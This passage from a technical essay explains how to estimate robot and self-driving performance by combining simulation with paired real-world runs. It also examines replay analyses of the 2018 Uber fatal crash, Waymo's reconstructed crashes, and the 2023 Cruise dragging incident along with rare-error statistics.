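The first term on the right needs only simulation, so a team can estimate it from a very large number of runs, $N$. The second needs paired runs, in which the robot and the simulator face the same situation, and the team can afford only a small number of those, $n$. The estimate of real success is therefore

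$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i),$$

the mean over all the simulated runs plus the mean real-minus-simulated difference over the pairs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, took the formula from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. However poor the simulator, the estimate is right on average, provided that the pairs are a random sample of the situations in question. If engineers pick the easy ones for the robot, the correction will be too small.

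In an example with invented numbers, a policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired runs, the simulated robot succeeds 45 times and the real one 41 times. The simulated robot succeeds and the real one fails in five pairs, the reverse happens in one, and the two agree in the other 44. The mean difference is $(1-5)/50$, or −8 points, so the estimate is $90 - 8 = 82\%$.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the pairs. The standard error is roughly

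$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.1136}{50}} \approx 0.048,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 82% ± 9 points, or 73% to 91%. Ten million simulated runs would hardly narrow it.

The 50 real runs alone would have given 82% ± 11 points, so the simulator added about as much information as 15 more real runs. That is useful when each run takes a person several minutes, but far from enough to replace testing on the real robot.

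A simulator can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the simulated and real results had disagreed in 14 of the 50 pairs, nine in one direction and five in the other. The mean difference would still be −8 points and the estimate still 82%, but the margin would grow to more than 14 points, so the team would have done better to ignore the simulator. The formula helps only when the differences $Y-f$ vary less than the real results.

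### Trials of the formula on robot arms

Badithela and colleagues tried this with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects, giving partial credit for a successful grasp. Over repeated draws of 60 paired objects, its average score was 0.246 on the robot and 0.188 in the matching simulations. It scored 0.174 on some 700 further simulated objects, and adding the gap between robot and simulation gives a corrected estimate of $0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232$. The team estimates that this method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for the same precision. For a second, more general policy, it needed over 20% fewer.

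In one of their tests, the simulator did not help. The general policy scored 0.983 on the robot from three easier starting positions. The few real failures were unrelated to the simulated ones (the correlation was −0.05), and the paired differences varied twice as much as the real results. This is a problem for safety work because a policy that is ready for release should also fail rarely, so this test, though only one example, is the one that most resembles a product.

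In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the same formula against a much larger set of real runs. Their robot arm had to grasp a block shaped like a letter. For each of two policies, they collected 1,000 simulated runs, three separate sets of 20 pairs, and 300 real runs as a reference.

| Policy | 20 real runs alone | With the correction formula | 300 real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
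| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The corrected estimates vary much less from set to set, and the largest error for the first policy falls from 10 points to 6. All three estimates for that policy are too high, though the reference has a margin of about 5 points. Three sets are too few to show how often the formula would give a misleading estimate. Still, anyone who had run only the second set of 20 real trials would have estimated 55% for the policy. Badithela and colleagues note that sets of 20 to 40 real trials are normal in robotics.

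In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) treat estimating a robot's real-world performance as a series of bets. They show a case in which made-up distributions help estimate how accurately a real arm picks and places objects.

Paired runs matter even more for the newest simulators, which are video models that generate what the robot's cameras would see next. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes how such models show a robot completing a task after a grasp that should have failed. A straight line fitted to one baseline's results implies that a policy with no real successes would score nearly 9%. The improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, but this was measured against a conventional simulator, so nobody yet knows the error against a real robot. *No Free Checker* (2026) explains that when a model generates a success where the real robot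 would fail, the policy looks better than it is.

Simulators can also underestimate success. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a video simulator called Ctrl-World does this because it gets contact and motion wrong. The survey concludes that such simulators need to be validated against paired real outcomes, and cites a test that used more than 1,600 real trials to evaluate one built on Google's Veo video model.

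### Paired tests of driving simulators

The closest published equivalent for cars is *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which NVIDIA researchers tested their company's own simulator. NVIDIA sells chips and simulation software for self-driving cars. The researchers took 138 real drives through intersections and 75 around bends, rebuilt each one in simulation and ran the same driving policy there. They then compared how close the car came to other vehicles and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane in the real and simulated drives.

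The correlation between real and simulated drives was above 0.9 on both measures. With 781 further simulated intersections, the 138 real drives gave an estimate of the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precise as 807 real drives alone would have given. This is much larger than the gain for the robot arms. One likely reason is that the simulator builds each scene from a recording of the drive it is compared with, so it starts with the same road, traffic and weather. The result is weaker evidence about scenes in which the simulated car departs from the recording.

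Their formula slightly generalises the one above by multiplying every simulated result by a factor $\beta$, which the team estimates from the pairs. When simulation and reality are unrelated, $\beta$ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the real runs, so in theory the simulator can't make it worse. Badithela and colleagues object that with few pairs the method's error margins can be too narrow, and their own experiments with two simulators suggest this.

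Luo and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot that had learned to walk through reinforcement learning in simulation. Across 200 pairs, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following a commanded speed was only 0.07. They then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command, and this raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used up 50 of the pairs, so the variance of the estimate fell by only about 6%.

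Researchers outside the industry have also made paired comparisons, mostly on a smaller scale. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to choose test cases and then ran them with a real car on a test track. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran one driving system in reality, in a standard simulator and in a simulator with images rebuilt from real camera recordings. The system failed every run in the standard simulator, but with the rebuilt images it completed every run and stayed closer to the real vehicle's path. An engineer with only the standard simulator might have spent weeks looking for a fault in the driving software.

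Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call this a false alarm. The opposite case, which they call "false confidence," is when the simulator is easier than the real world and hides a failure, as Habitat did. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 132 compare simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions. Only 34 report any safety outcome, such as collisions, and just three report safety distances or near misses. Most studies measure whether the simulated images or the car's path look realistic, which is useful but doesn't establish whether the simulator would show a crash that the real car would have.

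### Rare errors behind a good average

The correction formula uses only averages, and an error that arises once in a thousand runs will probably not occur in any of 50 pairs. If it doesn't, the correction for it will be zero, and the estimate will still look excellent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling their method only one element of validation and naming the measurement of rare, extreme outcomes as a separate task.

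Errors can also cancel out. If a simulator wrongly passes the robot in five situations and wrongly fails it in five others, the mean difference is zero despite these ten errors. The correlation between policies can hide errors too, because an error that every policy makes equally often, and that the simulator always misses, doesn't change the policies' ranking.

Averaging over different kinds of test can hide even a common problem. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies in three simulators and on a real arm, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions, the layout of the table, the lighting and image quality, or the object itself. Results from one simulator, VLA-Arena, had a respectable average correlation of 0.725 with the real results. The correlation was 0.987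 for changes in wording but only 0.241 for changes in lighting and image quality, which matters more for a robot that will work next to a window. These figures are rough because they are based on only five policies. Changes in layout hurt performance most in VLA-Arena, whereas unfamiliar objects hurt it most on the real robot.

So it is worth checking the individual pairs as well as their mean. In the invented example, the simulation succeeded and the robot failed in five pairs, and a blind spot would show up in those five recordings. A reviewer could watch them all in an afternoon. Some of the mismatches will turn out to be chance, since a real robot can succeed and fail from the same starting position, so it makes sense to repeat each pair before attributing the mismatch to the simulator. If the robot keeps failing where the simulation keeps succeeding, the reviewer has found an error in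 the simulator, regardless of the average.

Paired runs cannot reveal errors in situations that the test room leaves out. Kadian and colleagues used cardboard boxes as obstacles because both the camera and the laser scanner could detect them easily. They kept tables and chairs out of the room because these have only thin legs at the scanner's height, so none of the 405 real runs could have shown whether a policy drives into chair legs.

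## The 2018 Uber test-car death and the replay of recorded crashes

A crash gives engineers a detailed recording of what a real machine did in a real place, which is one half of a paired run. They can produce the other half later by running the old software, or a repaired version, on the recorded event, a method called replay. Uber used replay after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night.

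The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The NTSB attributes the software's failure to its design and doesn't blame a simulator, so the case is evidence about records and replay, not about simulated training.

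### The last six seconds

The car recorded what its software made of Herzberg from the moment the radar first picked her up, about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
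| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
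| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors worked throughout. The software failed to predict that the woman would keep walking across the road because it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. Working out which way something is moving takes at least two positions, so after every change the software treated her as a new object with no known direction. It then predicted her path from the usual behavior of her new class, in which a vehicle or bicycle follows its lane and an unknown object stays put. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it was not designed to predict that pedestrians would cross the road away from a crosswalk.

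Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

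Removing the delay alone would have changed little. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). Uber's software also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. If the car had started braking at once within that limit, it would have reached her after about 1.23 seconds at a speed of roughly

$$19.3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 \times 1.23^2 \approx 15.5 \ \text{metres per second},$$

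or 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the same rough calculation gives 23 mph, which is much less dangerous but still a collision. The time to prevent the crash was in the preceding four seconds, when the software kept discarding her track.

### What the earlier records contained

Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training included closed-course exercises for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies. Uber's software design did not account for jaywalkers, and anyone who compared it with the training plan could have spotted the omission without watching any recordings.

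A review of past crashes would probably have missed the error that led to the 2018 death, because none of the earlier crashes involved a car hitting a pedestrian. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two more, passing pedestrians damaged a stationary test car. In the remaining two, the test car hit a bent post in a bicycle lane and, after the operator had swerved, a parked car.

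Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed a broader warning to senior staff. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to The Information, which first published the email. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) also reports his claim that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. That rate is hard to reconcile with 37 incidents in 18 months, though Miller may have included damage that happened while people were driving.

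Linder's *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (2018) reports that Miller also described a car that drove onto a pavement and continued along it, an episode he said the company "essentially ignored" for days. Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* (2018) reports that he asked for two operators in each car and that, according to a colleague, none of the recipients of his email replied. Uber told Linder that a manager did reply and promised to look into the claims. Miller does not describe the tracking fault in any of the press accounts. Acting on his email might still have prevented the death, because a second operator might have noticed that the first was not watching the road.

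Reviewing video of the operator would have exposed her inattention. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On her previous loop that night, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. When Uber checked other operators, usually after a report of a possible violation, it caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in under a year.

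Uber needed to review its ordinary trips to find the software fault, comparing each predicted path with what the person or vehicle did next. A program can do this without a crash or human labels. In the fatal crash, the software predicted 5.2 seconds before impact that an object would stay still, but 3.7 seconds later the object was partly in the car's lane. If a program had ranked such mismatches across thousands of trips, people crossing between junctions should have appeared near the top.

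The program would have to join up the fragments of each person's track first, since the live software had split them into separate objects. That is easier afterwards because later frames help to settle what the earlier ones showed. Uber would also have had to store its software's predictions from uneventful trips, and the NTSB describes such data only for the crash trip. (Uber did regularly review segments of camera video during development, but video alone doesn't show what the software predicted.)

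The fault was probably on record well before March 2018, because the cars often met jaywalkers, but nobody has published the first instance, so the detection delay is unknown. Operators could tag odd behaviour on a tablet, and those tags might have shortened the delay if engineers had followed them up. A former engineer quoted in Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* recalled that drivers felt "their feedback was not changing anything".

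### Uber's rerun of the crash

Before resuming road tests in December 2018, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross between junctions. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

NTSB investigators asked what difference the changes would have made. Uber replayed the crash with a September 2018 version of its software and reported that the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. According to Uber, this version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

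The NTSB describes this test in two slightly different ways. According to the final report, Uber simulated the circumstances of the crash, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes a simulation of "the sensor data from the crash". The difference matters because replaying real sensor data tests whether the software can recognise a person in those particular lidar points and images. A rebuilt scene tests recognition only if the simulated sensors are realistic, and not at all if the software receives a ready-made list of objects.

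The rerun was also a fairly easy test to pass, since the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. Passing it is weaker evidence that the car could handle a jaywalker who runs, stops halfway or steps out from behind a bus. The road tests couldn't settle that either, because in August 2019 Uber was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, whereas the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer later acquired the unit. The public record therefore gives a date for the repair but no date by which it had been shown to work in conditions like those in Tempe.

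### Open-loop and closed-loop replay

In open-loop replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data into the software with its original order and timing. They log what the software detects, what it predicts and the commands it would send to the car, then compare these with the original run. The recording doesn't react to those commands, so if the new software sends a command to brake, the next image still comes from a car that didn't brake.

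In closed-loop replay, a simulator carries out the driving software's command. It calculates where the car would be a fraction of a second later, moves the other road users, generates what the sensors would pick up from the new position and sends that to the software, which issues its next command. The cycle repeats until the simulated car stops, passes or crashes.

A simplified version of the Tempe crash shows why open-loop replay is limited. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 80 metres from a pedestrian. With the original software, the car doesn't brake and hits her four seconds later. With the new software, it brakes immediately at a moderate 3 m/s².

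| Seconds after braking starts | Recorded car's distance from impact point | Braking car's distance from impact point | Gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 m | 80 m | 0 m |
| 1 | 60 m | 61.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 40 m | 46 m | 6 m |
| 3 | 20 m | 33.5 m | 13.5 m |
| 4 | 0 m | 24 m | 24 m |

The gap between the recorded car and the braking car is $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds, so it grows with the square of the time. After one second the recorded images are still nearly right. After three, they show the pedestrian 20 metres away when she should be 33.5 metres away and smaller in the frame. The braking car stops after 6.7 seconds, about 13 metres short of her. By then the recorded car has already hit her, so no sensor recorded her finishing the crossing.

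The recording also can't show how Herzberg would have reacted if the car had been slowing down. The camera shows her looking over her shoulder towards it about a second before the collision. She might have hurried, stopped or carried on, and anyone replaying the crash in a closed-loop simulator has to assume one of these responses.

Open-loop replay can therefore show whether new software would have recognised a hazard and decided to brake in time. Determining whether the car would then have stopped safely requires closed-loop replay, or at least a calculation of the stopping distance. In Uber's rerun, the software recognised the hazard before braking, while the recorded view was still accurate, so that part of the result could be based on real data even if the rest needed a simulator.

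Simulators supply the missing views in several ways. Some skip the images and give the software a list of objects. Others draw the scene with computer graphics, rebuild it from the original recordings, or generate the camera views with a learned video model, often called a world model. The rebuilt scenes can be good, as NVIDIA's paired tests and the Cam2Sim comparison showed.

Those results are less reassuring for crash replay, because a successful repair necessarily takes the car off the recorded path, and World Engine's deteriorating images suggest that replay becomes less accurate there. An accuracy figure for crash replay would need to be reported with the car's distance from the recorded path, since an average over drives that stayed close to it could hide large errors further away.

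### Waymo's simulated collisions and reconstructed deaths

When a safety driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, the car can't record what it would have done next. The same problem arose when careful overseers supervised the game-playing agents. Waymo used closed-loop replay to simulate what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix and lists the contacts predicted by these simulations alongside every real collision. Reviewers could therefore examine an error before it hurt anyone.

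Waymo later checked these simulated collisions against its library of test scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a review of 419 that followed takeovers. In all of them, the Waymo car was responding to someone else's action. The library had no matching scenario for 106 of the collisions, or 25%, so Waymo added more scenarios. By the end it held over 13,000 for San Francisco and Phoenix, drawn from driving data and from a systematic search for relevant situations. Such a large gap in a deliberately built library is good evidence that reviewing real drives finds situations that test designers overlook.

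Replaying a large library also reveals a repair's other effects. In one release, Waymo's cars slowed down in some situations where they had previously passed, and the earlier braking led to more simulated collisions. An engineer who replayed only the event that prompted a change could easily miss such an effect.

Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes simulations of 72 fatal crashes on roads in its Phoenix service area, none of which had involved Waymo's cars. For crashes between two vehicles, Waymo put its software first in the place of the vehicle that had started the conflict, then in the place of the one that had to respond. The simulated car avoided the crash or made it less severe in every case except those where another vehicle struck it from behind. It did so in all 20 simulations with a pedestrian or cyclist. The full paper, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed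 Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), presents the method as a way to study severe crashes despite their rarity.

Some of that success comes from how the exercise was designed. A car that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights won't start a crash that began with speeding or running a red light. The reconstructed crashes also come from human driving, so they test whether the software repeats human mistakes but give it few chances to make its own. A set of human crashes would not include an automated car's strangest errors, such as losing track of a walking pedestrian because the software has reclassified her.

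Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, made the comparison more demanding by also running a model of a human driver through reconstructed fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts that the simulated car entered as the responder, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for the human model, and it did better than the model in every conflict. This result is more useful than a count of avoided crashes because it allows for conflicts that a good human driver would also have escaped. It still depends on Waymo's simulation and on only 16 events.

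### Finding a cause by changing one thing at a time

Once a replay reproduces a failure, engineers can change something and run it again. If the failure disappears, what they changed contributed to it. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automated this for driving accidents. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026), which searches for causes in recordings alone, describes the ROCAS method as rerunning a scenario many times while altering both the software and physical parameters. The ROCAS method needs a scenario that a simulator can replay.

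Feng and colleagues give the example of a Tesla that braked hard because its Autopilot software recognised a stop sign in a picture on a roadside billboard. An engineer with a working replay could identify the trigger by deleting the billboard and seeing whether the car still braked. Cars will still meet such billboards on real roads, so the engineer would then restore it and alter the software, perhaps by requiring a stop sign to match the map, until the car drove past normally.

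The number of reruns grows quickly when causes act together. Trying ten possible changes one at a time takes ten runs, but trying every combination takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A simulator can run them all, which no test track could, but the engineer still has to choose the ten changes.

The Tempe crash also shows that finding a change that would have prevented a crash doesn't identify a single cause, since several changes might each have prevented this one. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force. Uber's simulation suggests that better software would have prevented it, and Volvo's suggests that the factory emergency braking probably would have. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing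 factors. Engineers can't use replay to assign responsibility in this way, but they can use it to find which repairs would have been enough.

### A simulator that missed the error the first time

Replaying a crash in simulation may not show whether a repair worked. If the simulator failed to reveal the error before release, it may lack whatever caused the error, and the repaired software will then pass for the same reason the original did. A robot that collided with a wall in Kadian and colleagues' laboratory would have slid along it in a replay with Habitat's old settings. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, so it could not have revealed a sensor fault. Validation can go wrong on real fleets too, as when Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a repair.

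The best reply is to run the old software first. If it fails in the replay as it did on the road, the simulator includes enough of the cause to produce the error, and a pass by the new software is some evidence of a repair. If the old software passes, the new software's pass is no evidence of a repair, but the engineers learn that their simulator is missing something and have a recording that can help them find it. The comparison needs several runs, because small differences in timing could decide the outcome when the software is reclassifying an object as quickly as it reclassified Herzberg. The NTSB's account of Uber's rerun gives a result only for the new software.

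Open-loop replay partly avoids the objection because it uses sensor data recorded in the real world rather than generated by a simulator. It would expose a failure to recognise a pedestrian even if no simulator had ever rendered pedestrians accurately.

However, reproducing the old crash does not show that the simulation is accurate after the repaired car leaves the recorded path. The simulator may use the wrong tyre grip for hard braking or assume that the pedestrian always keeps walking. Engineers can vary these assumptions. Volvo tried 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle. Its standard emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

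Investigators can also restage a crash with a real car. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard Volvo of the same model and year as Uber's test car, at the same speed, towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it, which broadly agrees with Volvo's simulation. The test supports the finding about Volvo's factory braking, but the result for Uber's revised software still depends on Uber's own simulation.

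## The 2023 Cruise pedestrian dragging and the arithmetic of rare errors

Uber's test cars often met jaywalkers, so the fault that killed Elaine Herzberg had probably left traces in the records of many trips. Other errors require such an unusual combination of circumstances that a fleet can drive for years before making one, and until then its records contain no example. A driverless car made such an error in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The car, operated by the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, ran over a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath, making her injuries much worse.

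The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with its regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. Both warrant some caution, because Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, as Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, and Exponent depended on data from Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the two reports' timelines and disagrees with several of their conclusions. Neither Exponent nor Cruise attributes the error to training in a simulator.

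### From the first impact to the dragging

The woman was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
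| −7.9 | She steps into the crossing while the Cruise car is doing 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; the car has sped up to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
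| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the car was hit, which the software inferred from its latest track of the object. The woman was so low and so close that the lidar sensors detected only one raised leg. From this poor track the software placed her beside the car, and a side impact called for pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed stopped, but Cruise's map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the car set off again after a twentieth of a second.

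Her lower legs were visible to the left-side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them, and the car stopped only because her body made one wheel turn differently from the others. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. As in the Uber crash, the software's classification of the pedestrian had been intermittent. Exponent rules this out as a cause of the dragging, because after a collision the system treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

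Exponent is less convincing on the first contact. It concludes that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But it also calculates that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her completely, and the Nissan had hit her two seconds before that point. Koopman also objects that the car more than doubled its speed while she was walking through its lane, because its learned prediction model predicted that she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since Exponent allows two to three seconds to react to a surprise at night and about another second to brake. But Exponent accepts that an attentive human would then have stayed put and found out what had happened.

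### Who saw the recording, and when

| Time | What was available, or who learned of the dragging |
|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 pm | The car's cameras record the dragging; remote staff connect within five seconds |
| 9:32 pm | Remote staff receive a 14-second video that ends before the car pulls over |
| 3 October, 2:14 am | The full 45-second video is ready, but no one gets a notification |
| 3:45 am | An engineer tells colleagues that the car moved with the woman underneath |
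| 6:28 am | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| 1:40 pm | The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, receives the full video |
| 6 October | Forbes publishes a local politician's account of the dragging |
| 13 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) receives the full video |
| 3 November | Cruise first mentions the dragging in a written crash report to NHTSA |

Cruise therefore took about six and a quarter hours to detect the dragging, but it might have taken seconds. One remote-assistance contractor later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman infers that the contractors understood what had happened almost at once. Quinn Emanuel could not interview them and found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew that night. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood along the road.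 Meanwhile, the incident team had rated the crash as minor, and managers were correcting news stories that left out the Nissan.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed NHTSA and the DMV later that morning. Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions. According to Cruise staff, a bad internet connection disrupted the video in both meetings, and nobody mentioned the missing part. The written report that afternoon and an update a week later both left out the dragging. Hours after its leaders knew otherwise, Cruise was still telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

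Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff meant to mislead regulators. Cruise later accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferral of prosecution. In a separate order, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty. Like the October report, four earlier crash reports were incomplete. They lacked details of what Cruise's software had done, and the company had by then amended them.

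Cruise's silence gave outsiders less reason to step in while cars with the fault were still on the road, though it did not cause the dragging. On 3 October Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The driverless cars kept running until the DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, and the company halted the rest of the fleet two days later.

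Whether Vogt's decision was reasonable depends on how often the error would recur. Cruise did not have an estimate until 26 October.

### The chance of seeing a rare error

Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate followed a three-week review of past driving data and extensive simulation. Cruise doesn't give the calculation or say whether the review found an earlier case.

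Engineers can make such an estimate by multiplying how often a situation occurs by the chance that the software then gets it wrong. If a car hits someone low on the ground once in 5 million miles and misjudges half of those impacts, the error occurs once in 10 million miles. Engineers can estimate the chance of error by simulating the situation thousands of times, if the simulator reproduces what the lidar can't detect.

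Let $r$ be the average number of events per mile and $m$ the number of miles driven. The chance of driving one mile without an event is $1-r$, so the chance of driving all of them without one is $(1-r)^m$. For small $r$ this is almost exactly $e^{-rm}$, and the chance of at least one event is

$$P = 1-e^{-rm}.$$

Quinn Emanuel puts Cruise's total driving at just over 5 million miles, without saying how many were driverless. At one event per 10 million miles, $rm = 0.5$ and the chance of having seen at least one is 39%. At one per 100 million, $rm = 0.05$ and the chance is 5%. So even at the higher rate, a perfect audit of every mile Cruise had driven would probably have found no example of the error. Retrospective review cannot find examples that have not yet occurred, even when the software has existed for a long time. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers versions produced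 from 26 October 2021, almost two years before the crash.

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that events are independent. Neither assumption quite holds, because the fleet's software keeps changing and a mile of empty suburb differs from a mile of Market Street at night. Encounters with pedestrians would be a better measure of exposure here than miles, but no one has counted them.

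The crash alone is weak evidence about the rate. One event in 5 million miles suggests that rate, but with only one event the 95% interval runs from about one in 0.9 million to one in 200 million, which includes Cruise's whole range. The crash was about eight times as likely under the highest rate in Cruise's range as under the lowest, which is some reason to give the higher rates more weight.

That comparison counts only the dragging, but a driverless car may have many possible errors. Suppose its software contains 100 different faults, each appearing on average once in 100 million miles. Any particular fault has a 5% chance of appearing in 5 million miles, but together they occur about once per million miles, so the chance that at least one appears is over 99%. The company could truthfully call each crash an extremely rare event while crashes continued at that rate.

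Vogt's appeal to the overall record also fails statistically. A fault that recurs every 10 million miles on average has a 61% chance of not appearing in a 5-million-mile record, so a good record is likely with or without the fault. The same rate implies about a 10% chance of another such event in the next million miles, and the lower rate implies about 1%. Deciding whether to ground the fleet required these probabilities and an estimate of how bad the injury would be.

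### Clean miles and the rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives $m$ miles without an event. To find the highest rate still compatible with that record, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

$$e^{-rm}=0.05, \qquad r=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{m}\approx\frac{3}{m}.$$

By the rule of three, after $m$ miles without an event, the event's rate is below $3/m$ with 95% confidence. On the morning of 2 October, Cruise had driven 5 million miles without a dragging, so it could rule out only rates above one in 1.7 million miles. That is six times the higher rate in its later estimate.

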